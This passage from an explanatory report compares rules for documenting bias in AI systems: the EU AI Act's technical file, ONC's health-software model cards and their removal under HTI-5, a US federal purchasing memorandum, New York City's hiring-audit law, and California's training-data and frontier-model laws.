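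| US certified health software | Software developers: 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply | Selected users, such as hospital staff | Fairness results in any form | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| US federal purchasing | Vendors: a model, system or data card and other documents | The agency that buys the model | No | Until 11 December 2027 |
| New York City hiring law | Employers: a summary of an independent audit | The public | Yes, including combinations | Enforced since July 2023 |
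| California training-data law | Developers: a summary of training data | The public | No | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California frontier law | Developers of the largest models: safety plans and reports | The public; the state gets incident reports | No | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York State frontier law | Much the same | Much the same | No | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### The EU's technical file

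The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and safety components in some products. A model that only assigns marketing discounts, like the one in the SIFT paper, would probably not count as high-risk.

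Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Providers must also examine the data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative".

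Under Article 11, providers write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* gives the required contents, beginning with the system's purpose, the provider's name and the relationship between this version and earlier ones. The annex goes on to require:

- datasheets on the training data, covering its provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning
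- the main design choices and the reasons for them, including assumptions about the people on whom customers will use the system
- the measures used to test for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory impacts
- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, as well as overall
- changes to the system during its life

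The annex's requirement for signed test reports comes closer to a bias history than anything a model card calls for. The signatures identify someone, but they don't show who approved the discount model's launch, the one fact that none of its four forms has a field for. "All test reports" should also include unfavorable ones. The discount team could only have learned that reweighing had failed by testing the model again, so the file should contain that test even though the annex has no heading for failed remedies.

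The annex leaves the choice of groups to providers and doesn't mention intersectional groups. It uses the word "datasheets" but doesn't include Gebru and colleagues' questions.

National authorities can demand the file, which providers must keep for ten years. Customers get instructions for use instead, which include the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring, so an outsider may never read the file unless something goes wrong.

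No provider has to have one yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus also simplifies the documentation for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones.

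The Omnibus could also make results by group easier to produce. European data protection law restricts the use of some sensitive attributes, including race, religion and health. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough, as long as they recorded why it was strictly necessary. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this work. Missing demographic labels have been a problem since the first datasheets, and privacy law will now be a weaker justification for leaving them out.

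In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) proposed turning the act's requirements into machine-readable fields. Dataset suppliers, model suppliers and the provider would each fill in a YAML card on their own part of a system, and a program would apply if-then rules to all the cards to predict whether the whole system complied. The proposal suits a market in which a company may build on a model without having any contact with its makers. It could also save money, since the EU's impact assessment estimated that a documentation review would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems.

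The preferred values on these cards are numbers or true/false answers, because a program can process them most easily. But a "true" for having examined a dataset for bias is correct whether the examination took ten minutes or three months. Article 10's requirements depend on words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate", and a person has to judge whether those words apply before an if-then rule can use the answer.

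### General-purpose models

The EU has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers prepare three records. The most detailed covers the model's design, training, testing and data, including any methods for detecting "identifiable biases". Providers give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A shorter record, for companies that build products on the model, describes the type of data, where it came from and how the provider curated it, but doesn't have to cover bias. The public gets only the third record, a summary of the content used for training.

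A code of practice published in July 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form for the first two records. The form lists the intended readers of each item, which is an unusually clear way to serve different audiences. IBM's researchers used separate factsheets for the same purpose. Providers that choose not to sign the code must still meet the underlying duties.

The item on bias calls for a description of the methods used on the data, but not for their findings or for error rates by group. A provider could describe its filter for offensive text without reporting how well the model answers questions in different dialects. From December 2027, the company that puts the model into a hiring product will need such results for its own technical file, and may have to run the tests itself.

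### The American health label

The most detailed American requirement for fairness information is about to end. It applies to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

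Under a requirement ONC finalised in late 2023, developers of certified health records software had to supply 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool that came with it, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists the attributes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the requirement as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

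| Subject | Number of attributes | Number for which developers could say "not available" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the tool fair | 2 | 0 |
| Validation on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured validity, fairness and effect on patients | 5 | 3 |
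| Monitoring after release | 4 | 2 |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

Eight of the 31 items mention fairness or bias. Developers had to report how fair the tool was on test data from the same source as its training data, but they could answer "not available" for its fairness on data from elsewhere or at the hospital using it. A tool trained and tested on patients in Boston could therefore have a complete label without any evidence that it worked fairly in Indianapolis.

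The regulation didn't specify a fairness metric or which groups to compare. It listed attributes such as race, sex, language and date of birth, but developers used that list to describe the tool's inputs and the make-up of its data, not to break down its results. One developer could report a disparate impact ratio and another a gap in false negative rates, so a hospital choosing between their tools couldn't compare the two figures.

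The software had to show the attributes to "a limited set of identified users", so patients and outside researchers had no right to see them. This also made it hard to count how many developers had filled them in well, as researchers have done with the cards on Hugging Face. The identified users could change entries and add new ones, which let a hospital record its own results, but the criterion didn't require the software to keep the text that a user replaced.

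Developers also had to analyse each tool's risks in eight areas, including fairness, take steps to reduce those risks, and describe this work.

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the required attributes, which it called an AI "model card". In a letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, the same comparison that inspired the Dataset Nutrition Label.

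ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria rather than the 34 it had proposed, but it kept its proposal to remove the model card requirement. The rule also removes the duty to manage risks, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The main changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The model card requirement is still in the regulations in early December, but developers have little reason to improve a model card that they can drop within weeks.

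Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety came under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination.

The point about clinicians is probably true, but it is a poor reason to abolish the cards. Engineers who build radios read the datasheets for the capacitors, even though listeners don't. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some said the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. Neither side seems to have had good evidence of how often those teams used the cards.

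The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers the entire rule, including the 14 abolished criteria, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. The figure is the present value of savings of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%.

The rule against discrimination, which ONC now relies on, can't fully replace the source attributes. Health providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age, disability and similar attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile (2024). Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a tool that relies only on proxy features. The duty also falls on the hospital, which may not know a tool's inputs. The source attributes included that information, so ONC is removing one of the easiest ways for a hospital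 to comply.

A hospital can still write the 31 attributes into its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to insist on them, but a small rural hospital probably doesn't.

### What federal agencies ask of vendors

On 11 December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies what to demand from companies that sell them large language models. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), includes a request for model cards, which another part of the US government was planning to abolish at the time.

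It implements an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers ("ideological neutrality").

For each purchase, agencies must request four things:

1. A policy on acceptable uses of the model.
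2. A model, system or data card.
3. Guides or other help for users.
4. A way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they obtain free under open-source licences. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

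The memorandum describes what cards often contain, such as a summary of training, known risks and benchmark scores, but doesn't require any of it. A vendor could therefore meet the request with a card that doesn't mention bias. Agencies that want more can ask for the vendor's bias tests and methods, its standing instructions to the model, and its content filters. They can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's regulations, so a vendor that adjusted its model for the EU's AI Act may have to disclose this to an American agency.

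In the memorandum, bias means a political slant, which isn't one of the four meanings set out at the start. The memorandum's example of a bias test is a pair of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for two poems, each praising a politician from a different party, and check whether it refuses to write one of them. The method resembles Jigsaw's, which put different identity terms into the same sentence, but it tests for political slant. A model could treat both parties identically and still give worse answers to people who write in African-American English.

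The neutrality principle is aimed at judgements that developers build in on purpose, but unequal error rates are usually accidental. Nobody has suggested, for example, that Microsoft or IBM meant their software to misclassify darker-skinned women. The memorandum's closest reference to performance across groups is a remark that agencies will sometimes need benchmark scores in several languages.

A writer in Lawfare doubts that the administration is serious even about ideological bias. The article reports that a coalition including the writer's organisation had warned the budget office that buying Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would violate an order on neutral AI.

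The documents go to the agency, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish them. Agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Developers described two motives to Reuel's team, winning customers and complying with rules. A purchasing rule could provide both, but this one would improve reporting of group results only if an agency chose to ask for them.

### New York City's hiring audits

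New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city about the tool.

The summary gives the tool's selection rate for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. It also gives each category's impact ratio, which is the disparate impact ratio with the most-selected category as the reference group. Including the combinations is a strength, because they could expose a tool that rejected mainly Black women. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

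Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, auditors calculate the share of each category that scores above the sample median. This measure can hide a large gap among the top candidates. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large second group score above the median, a ratio of 0.67. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the employer interviews only the top 5% of all candidates, it will interview about 7.4% of the first group and 2.6% of the second, a ratio of about one third.

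*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that keeps a person nominally in charge can conclude that it doesn't have to post anything.

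Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had the most reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them or to stop using the tool. The posted audits aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

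### Training data and catastrophes

Of these rules, California's AB 2013 comes closest to requiring a public datasheet. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including who owns the data, how much there is, when the developer collected it, how they cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

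These are mostly questions a copyright owner or privacy lawyer would ask. Developers don't have to say whom the data represent, whether the sample is skewed or who labelled it. BookCorpus's creators would have had to disclose that it contained copyrighted books, but not that romance novels were overrepresented. The law calls for a "high-level summary", so vague answers may be enough.

The best-known American AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act, hardly cover bias. They apply to developers of the most powerful models and focus on severe risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and report serious incidents to the state. With each new model, they must also publish a report that includes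 the model's intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments.

Developers may put that information in a model card or system card, so the law gives them a reason to keep publishing cards. However, the only test results it requires them to summarise are about catastrophes. A chatbot that gave worse medical advice to some groups could harm far more than 50 of their members over several years without causing an incident of the kind the law describes.

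### A public summary or a full file

New York City requires employers to publish a short summary, while the EU will require providers to keep a long file for the authorities. A job applicant can read the impact ratios in the New York summary but can't learn whether an earlier version of the tool did worse, which remedies failed or why the employer considered the final ratio acceptable. European regulators, but not applicants, will be able to ask for the dated test reports behind such decisions.

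The usefulness of a private file depends heavily on how well the regulator checks it. The Comptroller's auditors could find what the city had missed partly because employers were supposed to post their audits on public websites. If a European authority fails to notice that a technical file is poor, journalists and researchers will have no copy to check. A company can be franker in a private file, although it knows that the authority may use the contents against it.

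None of the rules in the table requires organizations both to publish bias results and to keep the full records behind them. SB 53 offers a partial model, although its requirements are not about bias. Developers may black out trade secrets and some other sensitive material in the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule for hiring tools could require employers to publish results for each group and keep every dated test behind them. An inspector could then check whether an employer had run several audits and published only the best one.

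Lawsuits can also make government records public. Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the pilot's first three months, the Medicare agency sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without announcing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

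In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total to 84%. Nonalgorithmic's account doesn't break these figures down by patient group, so they don't show whether the AI delayed treatment more often for some groups than for others. Checking this would require the agency to have recorded who the patients were.
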